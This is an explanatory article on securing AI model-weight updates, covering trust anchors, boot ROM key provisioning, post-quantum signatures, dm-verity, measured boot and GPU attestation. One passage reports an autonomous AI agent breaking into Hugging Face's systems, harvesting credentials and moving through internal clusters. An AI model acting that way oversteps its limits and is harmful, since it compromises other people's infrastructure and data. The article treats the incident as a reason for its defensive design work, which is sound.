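# Secure bootstrapping of verification keys and signed model-weight updates for AI systems

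## What has to be trusted before anything can be checked

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Developers revise them often, and every machine that runs the model must then get a new weights file from elsewhere. In a signed update, the developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the file, and the machine checks it with a key before loading the file, so that strangers can't supply their own. Secure bootstrapping is the task of getting the first such key, and the program that uses it, onto the machine when there is no earlier key to check them with.

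When a server that runs a language model starts up, it might download 140 gigabytes from a storage service under the name of the model's new version. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how this usually works on KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. A program called the storage initializer downloads whatever bytes it receives and passes them to the model server without checking them against anything. If someone has broken into the storage, pointed the version name at a different file or intercepted the connection, the server starts normally and serves the substitute.

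A server cannot verify a download using only what the download contains, because whoever supplied a false file could also have supplied a false label, checksum and key. To check the file, the server must already have information that reached it by another route.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The simplest thing it could hold is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces the 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such a function secure when it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash or to find two different messages with the same hash. Different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, but nobody has a practical way to find a pair. NIST's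 *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* also notes that any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash.

A server that already holds the hash of the right file can hash whatever file it receives and load it only if the two hashes match. Kliukovkin has proposed this for KServe under the name digest pinning, with the expected hash written into the specification that sets which model the platform runs. The comparison catches corrupted downloads, tampered storage and version names that now lead to a different file. However, someone has to deliver a new hash for every release over a channel the server already trusts. An attacker who can rewrite the specification can also replace the hash with one of their own, so the proposal assumes that the specification is sound.

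Signatures remove the need for a fresh delivery each time. The signer generates a key pair, keeps the private key sk secret and gives the public key pk to anyone who wants it. To sign a file m, the signer computes σ = Sign(sk, H(m)) and sends σ along with m. The recipient hashes the received file and runs Verify(pk, H(m), σ), which returns accept or reject. Without sk, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that Verify accepts for a new file, so a server that holds pk can check every later release signed with sk.

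According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Verification ties a file to a key but doesn't establish who owns the key. If an attacker gets the server to use the attacker's own public key, anything the attacker signs will pass every check.

Certificates address this by having an organisation, called a certificate authority, vouch for the key. A certificate is the authority's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, usually with limits on what the key may do. The certificates, the authorities and the rules about which keys may sign what make up a public-key infrastructure, or PKI. But to check the developer's certificate, the server needs the authority's public key. That key may come in a certificate from a higher authority, whose own key also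 needs vouching for.

Reddy and Wallace (2010) write in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* that a verifier can use a key only if someone configured it on the machine in advance or a chain of certificates links it to another key configured in advance. A self-signed certificate, which is signed with the private key matching the public key it contains, isn't enough, since a forger can make one just as easily.

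### Where the regress stops

The key at the end of the path is a trust anchor: a public key, or the hash of one, that a device accepts without further proof. Reddy and Wallace stress that anchors have only local significance, so a key is an anchor only on machines where somebody has installed it as one. Confidence in an anchor therefore has to come from outside the system, typically from a person comparing the key's hash with a copy from an authoritative source. They recommend limiting this manual check to the initial anchors and letting software check later additions automatically.

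They also attach data to each anchor that limits what it may be used to verify. In their example, someone installs a key to check timestamps, but if several applications share the store that holds it, another application may accept the key for a different purpose. A model server runs the same risk. Ordinary operating systems come with many anchors for authenticating websites, and an update checker that used that store could let any of those authorities certify a signer of weights. The checker therefore needs its own store, perhaps containing a single key.

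A program has to read the anchor, hash the file, run Verify and act on the result. An attacker who replaces that program does not need to forge a signature, even if the anchor is correct. The designer therefore has to trust the mechanism that does the checking as well as the key. A root of trust is the hardware and unchangeable code whose correct behaviour the designer assumes and on which all later checks rest. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes a shorter definition, "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* includes the cryptographic keys in the flash memory that holds a server's start-up firmware in the "Root of Trust for Update", so the anchor is part of the root.

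AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, gives a stricter definition from the international standards ISO/IEC 11889 and 27070, under which a root of trust is a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. This is the reason to keep the bottom verifier small. It is the only program on the machine that cannot have something beneath it to check it. If it sits in a chip's boot ROM, the code that the manufacturer fixes when making the chip, nobody can repair it later. All the assurance has to come from people reading and testing the code before it ships, which gets harder with every added feature.

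*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), an IETF document about small connected devices, says that the code that reads an update's manifest, the signed description of its contents, should be small and simple. The program that starts the device may also use this code, which makes it part of the trusted system. The code is also exposed in a way that most trusted code isn't, because it has to read some unverified data to find the signature.

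A verifier that small will not load a large language model by itself. It checks the signature of a somewhat larger program and runs it, and that program checks the next, forming a chain of trust. *Chain of Trust Introduction* (2019), from the UEFI Forum, the industry group that specifies how PCs start, explains that rules protecting firmware against improper modification don't by themselves stop a machine from starting in a compromised state, so some mechanism must validate every section of code that loads before the operating system. The same reasoning applies to later programs, up to and including the one that reads the weights. If C₀ is the root and each program Cᵢ checks Cᵢ₊₁ before running it, then confidence in Cₙ depends on C₀ being correct and on every program in between doing its own check properly. A faulty check in one program leaves every later program open to tampering, even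 if the faulty program was validly signed.

### Why weights need the protection that code gets

Moran describes a firmware update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", and nearly the same is true of a weight update. The program that runs a model stays much the same from one release to the next, while the weights determine its output, so whoever replaces the weights replaces the model's behaviour. Yet the usual rules about signed programs don't cover weights, because the processor treats them as data, multiplying them with other numbers but never executing them.

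Model weights are harder to inspect than code. Google, announcing the first stable version of a model-signing library made with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". An attacker might alter the numbers slightly or build in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. A reviewer can read the changed lines of a program but can't interpret several billion changed numbers in the same way, so the recipient depends much more heavily on knowing where the file came from. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* takes the same view of deployment, noting that accepting these artifacts involves more than data transfer because they shape a model's behaviour.

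Some model packages also contain executable code. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran disclosed flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library had a check to stop unreviewed code from running when someone loaded a model. The library requested a configuration file, checked it, and then made a second request to load the model. An attacker who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get code past the check. One of the other flaws did not depend on timing. A file named None.py in the repository ran on loading because the check did not cover it. Hugging Face's fix moved the check to the loading step.

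Anyone building a verifier for weights could make the same mistake. The verifier must hash the exact bytes that the machine then loads. Kliukovkin acknowledges such a gap in the KServe proposal. The storage initializer would check the file once, at start-up, so a malicious program sharing the storage volume could alter it afterwards.

### The attackers

How much of this machinery a system needs depends on who might interfere with it. The least demanding case is an attacker who can read and change network traffic. An encrypted connection helps, but it only authenticates the machine at the other end, and weights often pass through third-party caches and distribution networks. Moran concludes that a design meant for broadcast or for such networks can't rely on connection security and must protect the manifest and the file directly.

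The model host may itself be compromised. Hugging Face, which hosts models for much of the field, had an intruder in its production systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a processing machine, and the intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) later reported that the customer content the agent reached was limited to five datasets. The weights therefore seem not to have been altered, but people who downloaded a model that weekend had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation to know that, unless the developer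 had signed the model and they held the developer's key.

Insiders can tamper with a model before the file reaches any host. Google describes the usual path of a model: one team trains it, another adjusts it for a task, and another builds it into an application, often in different companies. A malicious employee, or an outsider with an employee's access, can change the weights at any handover. For this reason, *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, calls for integrity checks at every step. But a signature made at the end of training exposes only later changes, and Google explicitly assumes that the training systems are sound. An insider who can sign is even harder to stop, and the remedy is to divide signing power among several people.

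Anyone who steals a signing key can produce signatures that pass verification just as the owner's do, so examining a signature cannot reveal the theft. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) therefore makes the security of the whole system depend on keeping private keys secret. The defences are hardware that signs without releasing the key, rules that require more than one signer, and a way to tell machines to stop accepting a key.

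Finally, an attacker may have physical access to the machine. This matters more in the factories, hospitals and vehicles that Microsoft has in mind, where the customer owns the equipment, than in a guarded data centre. An attacker who can rewrite the disk can replace an anchor stored on it, and the next forged update will then pass. The anchor, or at least its hash, has to be stored where rewriting the disk can't change it, such as in fuses, which are bits on the chip that can be set only once. Some of these machines also work offline, so they can't contact a server to check whether a key is still valid.

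### What the check should establish

All of this concerns integrity, meaning that the file is unaltered. Secrecy, meaning that nobody steals the file, is a separate problem with separate tools. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original intact, and its signature still verifies. Encryption doesn't always protect integrity. If a server publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt files for it, an attacker can encrypt a substitute model just as the developer would. Moran requires authentication and integrity protection for firmware but makes confidentiality optional. KServe, by contrast, had already merged support for encrypted models when Kliukovkin's integrity design was still under review. To keep weights secret, a server must guard a decryption key, but its verification key can be public as long as nobody can replace it.

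An update check should establish that the update comes from the right signer, is unaltered, is the current version, and is meant for the server receiving it. These properties correspond to four of the decisions Moran lists for a device applying an update. A signature over the weights alone establishes only the first two. An attacker could still send last year's release, validly signed but known to be flawed, or send one customer's model to another customer's server. To prevent this, the signer must put a version number and a description of the intended recipient in the manifest and sign them together with the file's hash. Before the file arrives, the server must already have a verifier it can rely on and a trust anchor. To check the manifest's version and recipient, it also needs its own identity and a record of the last version it accepted, which an attacker must not be able to roll back.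 The server can then establish where the weights came from and that they are the ones meant for it now, but not that they are safe to run.

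## Fixing the first key in hardware

Chip makers put the verifier and the first key in boot ROM and fuses, out of reach of an attacker who has access to the disk. Most makers keep the details private, but two designs are public. Caliptra is a block of circuitry, about a quarter of a square millimetre, that manufacturers build into larger chips such as server processors and GPUs. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote its specification, and CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-hardware project under the Linux Foundation, publishes it. OpenTitan is a similar open design, and its Earl Grey version is a standalone chip.

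The first key in either design checks firmware, the low-level code that starts a machine. The key that checks weights is in software later in the chain of trust.

### From reset to the first jump

When the power comes on, the surrounding chip copies the fuse values into registers that Caliptra can read, then locks the registers against writing. Caliptra's own small processor starts executing its boot ROM. The ROM tests its cryptographic functions on inputs with known answers and stops the boot if any result is wrong. It then signals that it is ready, and the surrounding chip passes Caliptra a firmware package.

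The package opens with an unsigned part that contains public keys, signatures and two lists of key hashes. Anyone could have written this part, so the ROM has to tie it to the fuses before using any key in it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the ROM, sets out how. The ROM computes a SHA-384 hash over the two lists together and compares it with the 384-bit value in a fuse field named FUSE_VENDOR_PK_HASH. It then hashes the public key that the package proposes to use and compares the result with the matching entry in the list. Finally it looks up the revocation fuse for that entry. If L is the pair of lists, F the fuse value, and rᵢ the revocation bit for key i, the ROM accepts the key pkᵢ only when

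H(L) = F, H(pkᵢ) = Lᵢ and rᵢ = 0.

The ROM does this for two vendor keys, one for ECDSA (a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm) and one for an algorithm meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It also checks two keys belonging to the machine's owner, usually the company that runs it, against a separate hash. It then verifies four signatures, two from the vendor and two from the owner, so neither party can install firmware alone. But if nobody has programmed the owner's hash, the ROM accepts whatever owner keys the package contains.

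All four signatures cover only a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hashes of the two firmware images, so the ROM can check everything else by hashing. The table also contains a security version number, which the ROM compares with a counter in fuses to reject old releases. If every check succeeds, the ROM jumps to the first image. If any check fails during a cold start, the ROM records an error code and doesn't run the firmware. The design also guards against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or clock to make a check go wrong. The function that verifies one type of signature returns 0xAAAAAAAA for success and 0x55555555 for an error. These values differ in all 32 bits, so flipping a few bits can't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

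Earl Grey's ROM reads complete public keys from one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, hashes the next program and verifies its signature. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, it checks fields such as the program's boundaries and start address before it checks the signature. After these checks, it either jumps to the program or shuts the chip down.

These are the Caliptra fuses that bear on the choice of key:

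| Fuse field | Bits | When someone programs it | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Vendor key hash | 384 | During manufacture | Commits to the vendor's lists of keys |
| ECDSA revocation | 4 | In the field | Disables individual ECDSA keys |
| LMS revocation | 32 | In the field | Disables individual LMS keys |
| ML-DSA revocation | 4 | In the field | Disables individual ML-DSA keys |
| Owner key hash | 384 | In the field | Commits to the owner's keys |
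| Post-quantum key type | 2 | In the field | Selects LMS or ML-DSA |
| Firmware security version | 128 | In the field | Sets the oldest acceptable version |

LMS and ML-DSA are quantum-resistant signature algorithms. The specification marks its fuse map as awaiting an update for version 2, so a chip designer should confirm these details before relying on them. Fewer bits may also be usable than the sizes suggest. CHIPS Alliance notes in its description of the fuse layout that storing each of the 32 LMS revocation bits redundantly, to guard against faulty fuses, would leave 16 or fewer usable unless the hardware supplies the redundancy.

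### Burning in the key

Before manufacturing begins, the vendor generates its signing keys, ideally inside hardware security modules (HSMs), which sign without releasing the private key. It then gives the factory a hash of its key lists. The hash need not be secret, but the factory must write the correct one into the chip's fuses, because anyone who substitutes their own hash controls the chip's firmware for the rest of its life.

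A Caliptra chip starts unprovisioned, then moves to a manufacturing state, in which the factory burns the vendor's hash, and finally to a production state. Under the specification, an unprovisioned chip doesn't enforce the comparison with the vendor's hash, because its fuses are still blank. If such a chip reached a customer, it would start firmware with anyone's signature. The factory therefore has to confirm both the hash and the final state before it ships the chip. It also has to lock the debugging port, which would otherwise let an outsider control the processor directly. If someone with authority later reopens the port on a production chip, the hardware first clears its secrets.

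Engineers need test keys during development, but these keys are dangerous if they still work in finished products. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* deals with this by giving every key a type. The factory puts a test key in slot 0, and the ROM accepts it only when the chip is in an unlocked test state or has been returned for repair. Slots 1 to 3 contain the production or development keys. When the chip enters production, the test key stops working even if nobody deletes it. The protection depends on the label, since a factory could still burn a carelessly handled key and mark it as a production key.

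The factory then locks the memory that contains the keys. The designers thought a successful malicious write was unlikely, but they locked the memory because an attacker might find a write that weakens a key and still produces a valid integrity code. The memory also contains a SHA-256 hash of all the key slots, which the ROM checks before it uses any key. A separate area records whether each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked. The factory leaves this area writable so that the owner can revoke keys later. The program that runs after the ROM must block writes to it before the owner's software starts, or malicious software could revoke every key and leave the machine unable to start.

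The buyer of a Caliptra chip can check the vendor and owner key hashes instead of trusting the factory. Caliptra includes these hashes in the measurements that go into a certificate it issues about its own firmware, so the buyer can compare them with the expected values before putting the machine into service. An owner who programs a hash in the field should make the same comparison, because no one can undo a mistake in a fuse.

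### A key or its hash, and how many

Storing a hash saves fuses when public keys are large. Four ECDSA keys of 96 bytes and four ML-DSA keys of 2,592 bytes take up 10,752 bytes, but Caliptra commits to all eight with a single 48-byte hash. However, each firmware package must then carry the key it uses, and the ROM must do extra comparisons. Hashes also let the vendor keep spare public keys unpublished until it needs them. This helps protect spare ECDSA keys against a future quantum computer, which would need the public key to work out the private one.

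Earl Grey has less reason to use hashes because its keys are already small. Each ECDSA entry takes 68 bytes, and each entry for SLH-DSA, its quantum-resistant algorithm, takes 40. Four of each, plus the 32-byte hash that protects them, take up 464 bytes. Reading the keys directly also keeps the ROM simpler. Neither approach lets the vendor add a key after manufacture, because Caliptra's hash covers the complete lists and Earl Grey's key memory is locked.

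If a device has room for only one key, the vendor cannot repair the damage when the private half is stolen. For example, signing keys leaked for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the earliest firmware on many PCs, and devices were still exposed years later. Binarly (2025), a firmware-security company, explains that this is because the hash that anchors the check is stored in fuses and no one can easily update it. If the device has several key slots, the vendor can release firmware signed with a spare key and then burn the stolen key's revocation bit.

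Extra slots also add risk, because every unrevoked key is valid from the first day. A thief who steals any one of four equivalent keys can sign with it. The spares are only an advantage if the vendor keeps them in different places, under different people's control, so that one break-in can't expose them all. Under those conditions, several slots are clearly better than one for a server that will run for years.

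### An algorithm that has to last

A designer may settle the ROM's contents a year or more before the chip goes on sale, and the chip may then run for ten years. Nobody can add a new algorithm to the ROM during that time. RSA, the oldest of the common choices, takes little computation to verify. With the usual public exponent of 65537, the verifier needs 16 squarings and one multiplication. An earlier version of OpenTitan used RSA with 3,072-bit keys. ECDSA offers comparable strength with much smaller keys and signatures. A large enough quantum computer would break both. Nobody has built one, but if somebody did, a ROM that accepts only RSA or ECDSA would continue to accept forged signatures.

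Hash-based signatures avoid this risk because their security depends only on a hash function. In LMS (Leighton-Micali Signatures), with the parameters Caliptra uses, the signer makes a one-time key by choosing 51 secret values and hashing each one 15 times. The public part of the key is a hash over the 51 end results. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to 192 bits, splits the hash into 48 four-bit digits and adds three checksum digits. For each digit d, the signature contains the corresponding secret hashed d times, and the verifier hashes it 15 − d more times to reach the end result. A forger could raise a message digit by hashing further, but that would lower the checksum, and matching the lower checksum would require running the hash function backwards.

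A Merkle tree joins 2ʰ of these one-time keys under a single public key, where h is the height of the tree. Each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. With Caliptra's height of 15, one LMS key can make 32,768 signatures. Each signature contains the one-time signature (1,252 bytes), 15 hashes of 24 bytes each for the path to the top of the tree, and 8 bytes of metadata, totaling 1,620 bytes.

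The drawback is that the signer has to remember which one-time keys it has used. Using one twice reveals two points on many of the hash chains, and an attacker can combine them to sign something else. Ordinary backups are therefore dangerous, because an HSM restored from a month-old copy would reuse the keys it had used since the copy was made. For this reason, NIST's standard for these schemes forbids exporting the private key from the module. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the vendor's trees in several HSMs in different locations, and Caliptra has room for 32 trees, which allow about a million signatures. A vendor that signs firmware once a day would use about 3,650 signatures in ten years, though the margin is smaller if the same kind of key has to sign several weight updates a day. XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) works on the same principle and also requires the signer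 to keep state.

ML-DSA needs no such record. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions. Its keys and signatures are much larger, and cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than hash functions. SLH-DSA relies on hashing and also needs no record, because it has so many one-time keys that the signer can select them pseudorandomly with little risk of a harmful repeat. However, signing is slow and the signatures are long.

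| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | No fixed limit |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | No fixed limit |
| LMS, height 15 | 48 | 1,620 | 32,768 |
| XMSS with SHA-256, height 10 | 68 | 2,500 | 1,024 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No fixed limit |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Up to 2⁶⁴ |

The most specific official guidance is CNSA 2.0, a set of algorithms for national security systems from NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency. NSA approves LMS and XMSS for signing firmware and software, and recommends the 192-bit form of LMS that Caliptra uses. It also approves ML-DSA-87 for all signatures, including those on firmware. *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Stern, 2024), a post to a public mailing list, clarifies that NSA does not allow multi-tree versions of the hash-based schemes, which stack one tree on another to get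 more signatures. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the CNSA 2.0 timetable is for firmware signers to prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use only those by 2030.

SLH-DSA is a NIST standard, but CNSA 2.0 leaves it out. Earl Grey could therefore meet a commercial buyer's needs and still be unsuitable for a US national security system. Elsewhere in the OpenTitan project, *Secure Boot* names ML-DSA-87 as the quantum-resistant algorithm instead.

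Both projects require a conventional signature as well as a quantum-resistant one. A forger would have to break both, which protects the chip if quantum computers arrive early or if someone finds a weakness in one of the newer algorithms. For a new server chip, ECDSA P-384 with ML-DSA-87 is probably the safest default. LMS is a better choice than ML-DSA-87 where the signer has several HSMs and strict procedures for tracking used keys. Caliptra's ROM contains both LMS and ML-DSA-87, and the two-bit key-type fuse lets the manufacturer choose between them after the chip design is final.

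### Three failures and what could be repaired

PKfail was a failure of provisioning. On a PC, the Platform Key sits at the top of UEFI Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, and its holder can change which other signers the machine accepts. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers, generated a test Platform Key, probably as part of its sample code, and expected the makers to replace it. Binarly's *PKfail* found that many had not. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reported 813 affected products, and some of the keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The private half of one had leaked in 2023. Candid.Technology reported that the affected firmware went back to May 2012, and Techzine reported that the problem had been on the public vulnerability list since 2016.

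Each PC maker could have prevented this by generating its own key in an HSM. A factory test that compared the installed key with a list of known test keys would have caught the makers that forgot, and in many cases searching the key's name for the warning would have been enough. Key types like those in Earl Grey would have disabled the test key in production machines. The mistake could be repaired because PCs keep the Platform Key in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, directs owners to firmware updates and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. The leaked Boot Guard keys could not be replaced this way. Rewritable storage makes a bad anchor easier to replace, but an attacker may be able to replace the anchor too, so the vendor has to protect the replacement procedure as carefully as the key.

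Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions in a processor, and AMD can correct it by issuing signed patches. In February 2025 AMD and researchers at Google disclosed a cryptographic flaw that could let processors from several generations of AMD's Zen family accept patches that AMD had not signed. AMD had used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, to reduce data to a short value before checking the signature. Such a code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by anyone who doesn't know the key. But someone who knows the key may be able to find two inputs with the same value, and a signature check is secure only if nobody can do that. Every processor also had to contain the CMAC key to do the check, so AMD could not count on the key staying secret.

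A standard hash function such as SHA-256 would have prevented the flaw, and an outside review by cryptographers would very likely have caught it. Caliptra and OpenTitan both use standard hash functions, and anyone can read their designs to confirm it. AMD could repair processors already in use because the routine that checked patches could itself be patched. Microcode patches disappear when the power goes off, so the machine's firmware has to install the correction at every start, before an attacker can load anything else. For servers that run confidential workloads, AMD also issued firmware that lets a remote customer confirm that the correction is installed.

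In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which were used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The ROM's code for restoring a device over USB mishandled memory, so a person with the phone in hand could run unsigned software at start-up, although the effect did not survive a restart. The signature algorithm and the keys were sound. Apple corrected the ROM in later chips but could not change it in phones it had already sold.

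The best prevention would have been simpler recovery code and heavier testing of the code that reads unverified data. Caliptra faces the same problem because its ROM handles more than a dozen kinds of command and can receive firmware over a recovery connection before it has checked a signature. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a partial remedy for versions of OpenTitan built into a larger chip. It divides the ROM into a small, unchangeable base and a second part that the manufacturer can correct with signed patches in OTP memory. The base checks each patch before applying it. The document describes the base as free of bugs, which is better read as a goal for its reviewers than as a fact about the chip. Any flaw they miss in the base can be fixed only with a new chip.

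## Carrying trust from the first key to the program that loads the model

Several programs run on an AI server after the boot ROM starts and before anything reads the weights. Firmware sets up the memory and devices, then starts a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel loads drivers, including the GPU's, and starts ordinary programs. One of these, the inference program, reads the weights from disk, copies them to the GPU and answers requests.

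Secure boot extends the chain of trust through these programs and halts the boot if a signature is invalid. On a typical Linux server, the firmware checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks its drivers. The checking usually ends there, because the kernel lets an administrator run any ordinary program. An intruder with administrator access could replace the inference program with a copy that never verifies weights, and the server would still restart without an error. Having the kernel check the inference program's signature too would prevent this, but that signature wouldn't cover the weights, which the program reads later as data.

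### Making the check impossible to skip

A designer has to bring the inference program into the chain, along with its libraries and the settings that select the weights. Linux can do this with dm-verity, a part of the kernel that verifies a read-only disk as programs read it. The image builder splits the disk image into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. The builder then packs the hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block with SHA-256, hashes those blocks, and repeats until only one block remains. The hash of that last block, the root hash, commits to the whole disk. This is a Merkle tree, like the one that joins the one-time keys in LMS. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the result against the tree, moving up until it reaches the root or a hash it has already verified. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails.

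The server has to get the root hash from somewhere an attacker can't change. Designers often put it on the kernel's command line, the settings the kernel receives at start-up, and sign the command line together with the kernel.

The same mechanism works for weights. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes how a hosting company runs models for its customers, with the weights on their own dm-verity disk. For 140 gigabytes of weights, the tree covers about 34 million blocks and needs four levels of hash blocks, which take up roughly 1.1 gigabytes. The inference program can't skip the check, because the kernel does it before handing over any data. Checking every read, rather than checking once at start-up, also leaves less opportunity to alter the weights between check and use. Once the weights are in memory, though, dm-verity no longer protects them.

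An intruder might still start a different inference program that reads from an unverified disk. The kernel therefore has to block programs from outside the verified image, and the server shouldn't have a remote login or debugger that someone could use to add code.

### Measured boot

Secure boot protects the server from running the wrong code, but it gives nobody else a way to tell what the server ran. Measured boot keeps a record for that purpose. Each stage hashes the next before starting it and adds the hash to a register in protected hardware. Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only extend it with a new measurement m, and the hardware then computes

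R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine resets. Many servers have such registers in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, where engineers call them platform configuration registers, or PCRs.

If the firmware measures the boot loader as m₁ and the boot loader measures the kernel as m₂, the register ends at H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). For example, suppose the register holds two digits and H, instead of being a real hash function, joins the digits and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The boot loader's measurement is 42, and 0042 leaves a remainder of 42. The kernel's measurement is 17, and 4217 leaves 46, so the register ends at 46. If an attacker alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 43, the register ends at 49. Measuring the original programs in the opposite order gives 93.

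The altered boot loader can't remove the 43, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. In this example, it could still produce the expected value by recording the kernel's measurement as 14, since 4314 also leaves a remainder of 46. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a measurement that brings the register back to the expected value.

Secure boot blocks code that lacks a valid signature. Used alone, it would still run an old, validly signed kernel with a known flaw, and nobody outside the server could tell. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of code in a register but doesn't block any of it, so an attacker's kernel would run, though the register would differ from its expected value. An AI server needs both, along with someone who reads the register and acts on it.

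### Attestation

A compromised server could report the expected register values instead of the real ones, so in remote attestation the hardware signs the values. The verifier, which is the party checking the server, first sends a random number. The hardware puts this number and the register values in a report and signs it with a key that software can't read. The random number shows that the report is fresh and not a recording from before an attack. An Intel report also contains the security versions of the platform's firmware, according to Prem's documentation of its fields.

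The verifier follows the signature's certificates to the chip manufacturer's root key, which is a trust anchor in the verifier's software. It then checks the random number, firmware versions and security settings, and compares the measurements with expected values that the server's developer published. Distrust, a security firm, warns that the guarantee fails if the report-signing key leaks or malicious code can run inside the protected environment.

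An attacker could forward the verifier's request to a healthy server and present that server's genuine report as their own. To prevent this, the attested machine generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in the report. Tinfoil's client software compares this key with the one securing its connection and sends no data if they differ.

If everything matches, the verifier can release a decryption key for the weights, so that a machine running other software can't read them. Withholding the key doesn't stop a machine from serving a different, unencrypted model, so the operator should also require a matching report before admitting a server to service. Microsoft recommends using the evidence to control where the scheduler places work and who gets credentials, and treats each key release as a lease that expires unless new evidence still matches.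 A report describes a server at one moment, and the server's state may change afterwards.

Even then, the CPU measures what is present when the machine starts, and the weights arrive later. Tinfoil (2026) deals with this by attesting the expected root hash of the weights together with the code that enforces it. This is how the parts fit together on its servers, which run each model in a virtual machine:

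| Part | What checks it on the server | How the report covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | CPU measures it | Directly |
| Kernel and initial file system | CPU measures them | Directly |
| Configuration file | Boot code compares it with a hash | The hash is on the measured command line |
| Inference program | Boot code starts the version in the configuration | Through the configuration |
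| Weights | dm-verity checks each read | The root hash is in the configuration |
| GPU | Boot code checks the GPU's own report | The measured boot code stops if the check fails |

A new set of weights therefore needs a new configuration, a new expected measurement and a restart. For weights that change several times a day, a designer could instead put the verification key in the measured image and have the measured loader check each update's signature. The report would then show that the server accepts only weights signed with that key, but not which release it has loaded. The loader could record the release by extending a register with the hash of every manifest it accepts. Intel's reports include registers for components loaded after start-up, which would suit this. The verifier would also need the ordered list of hashes to recompute the register's value.

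### The GPU as a second computer

A GPU has its own processors, firmware and keys, so it needs its own chain of trust. NVIDIA publishes little about the one in its H100. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the design from patents, presentations and experiments on the driver, the only open-source part. A small processor on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor, starts first and goes through secure boot. The driver, running on the server's CPU, then sends it the firmware for a separate control processor. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on this firmware before starting it. The driver can't be trusted to do this check, because an attacker who controls the server may send altered firmware or rewrite the GPU's start-up firmware, the VBIOS.

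During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses, and the GPU signs its attestation reports with a key that traces back to identities in the chip. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two security processors produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents contradict one of its presentations. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a security firm's evaluation of cloud GPUs, found that outsiders, including buyers, can't independently verify the trust anchors in the firmware.

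These reports are part of confidential computing, in which hardware protects a program and its data from the machine's operator. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's administrators and operating system can't obtain. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Microsoft explains that unless the whole path to the accelerator is protected, someone who controls the host may be able to modify decrypted weights, even if every check on the disk succeeded. Intel notes that a GPU alone isn't a complete protected environment and depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

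The driver in the virtual machine agrees on keys with the GPU through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report before enabling confidential mode. The virtual machine then encrypts the weights and puts them in a buffer that the host can read. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region that may take up about 90% of its memory. The H100 blocks outside access to this region but doesn't encrypt it, according to Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA's design doesn't aim to protect against attackers who open the chip's package and probe the connections inside, which the researchers consider highly impractical.

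A large model may need several GPUs, each with its own identity. Google Cloud has separate report formats for single-GPU and multi-GPU configurations, and its reports can also cover NVSwitch, the chips that connect the GPUs. A verifier that checked only one GPU would not detect old firmware on the others.

### What the GPU's report omits

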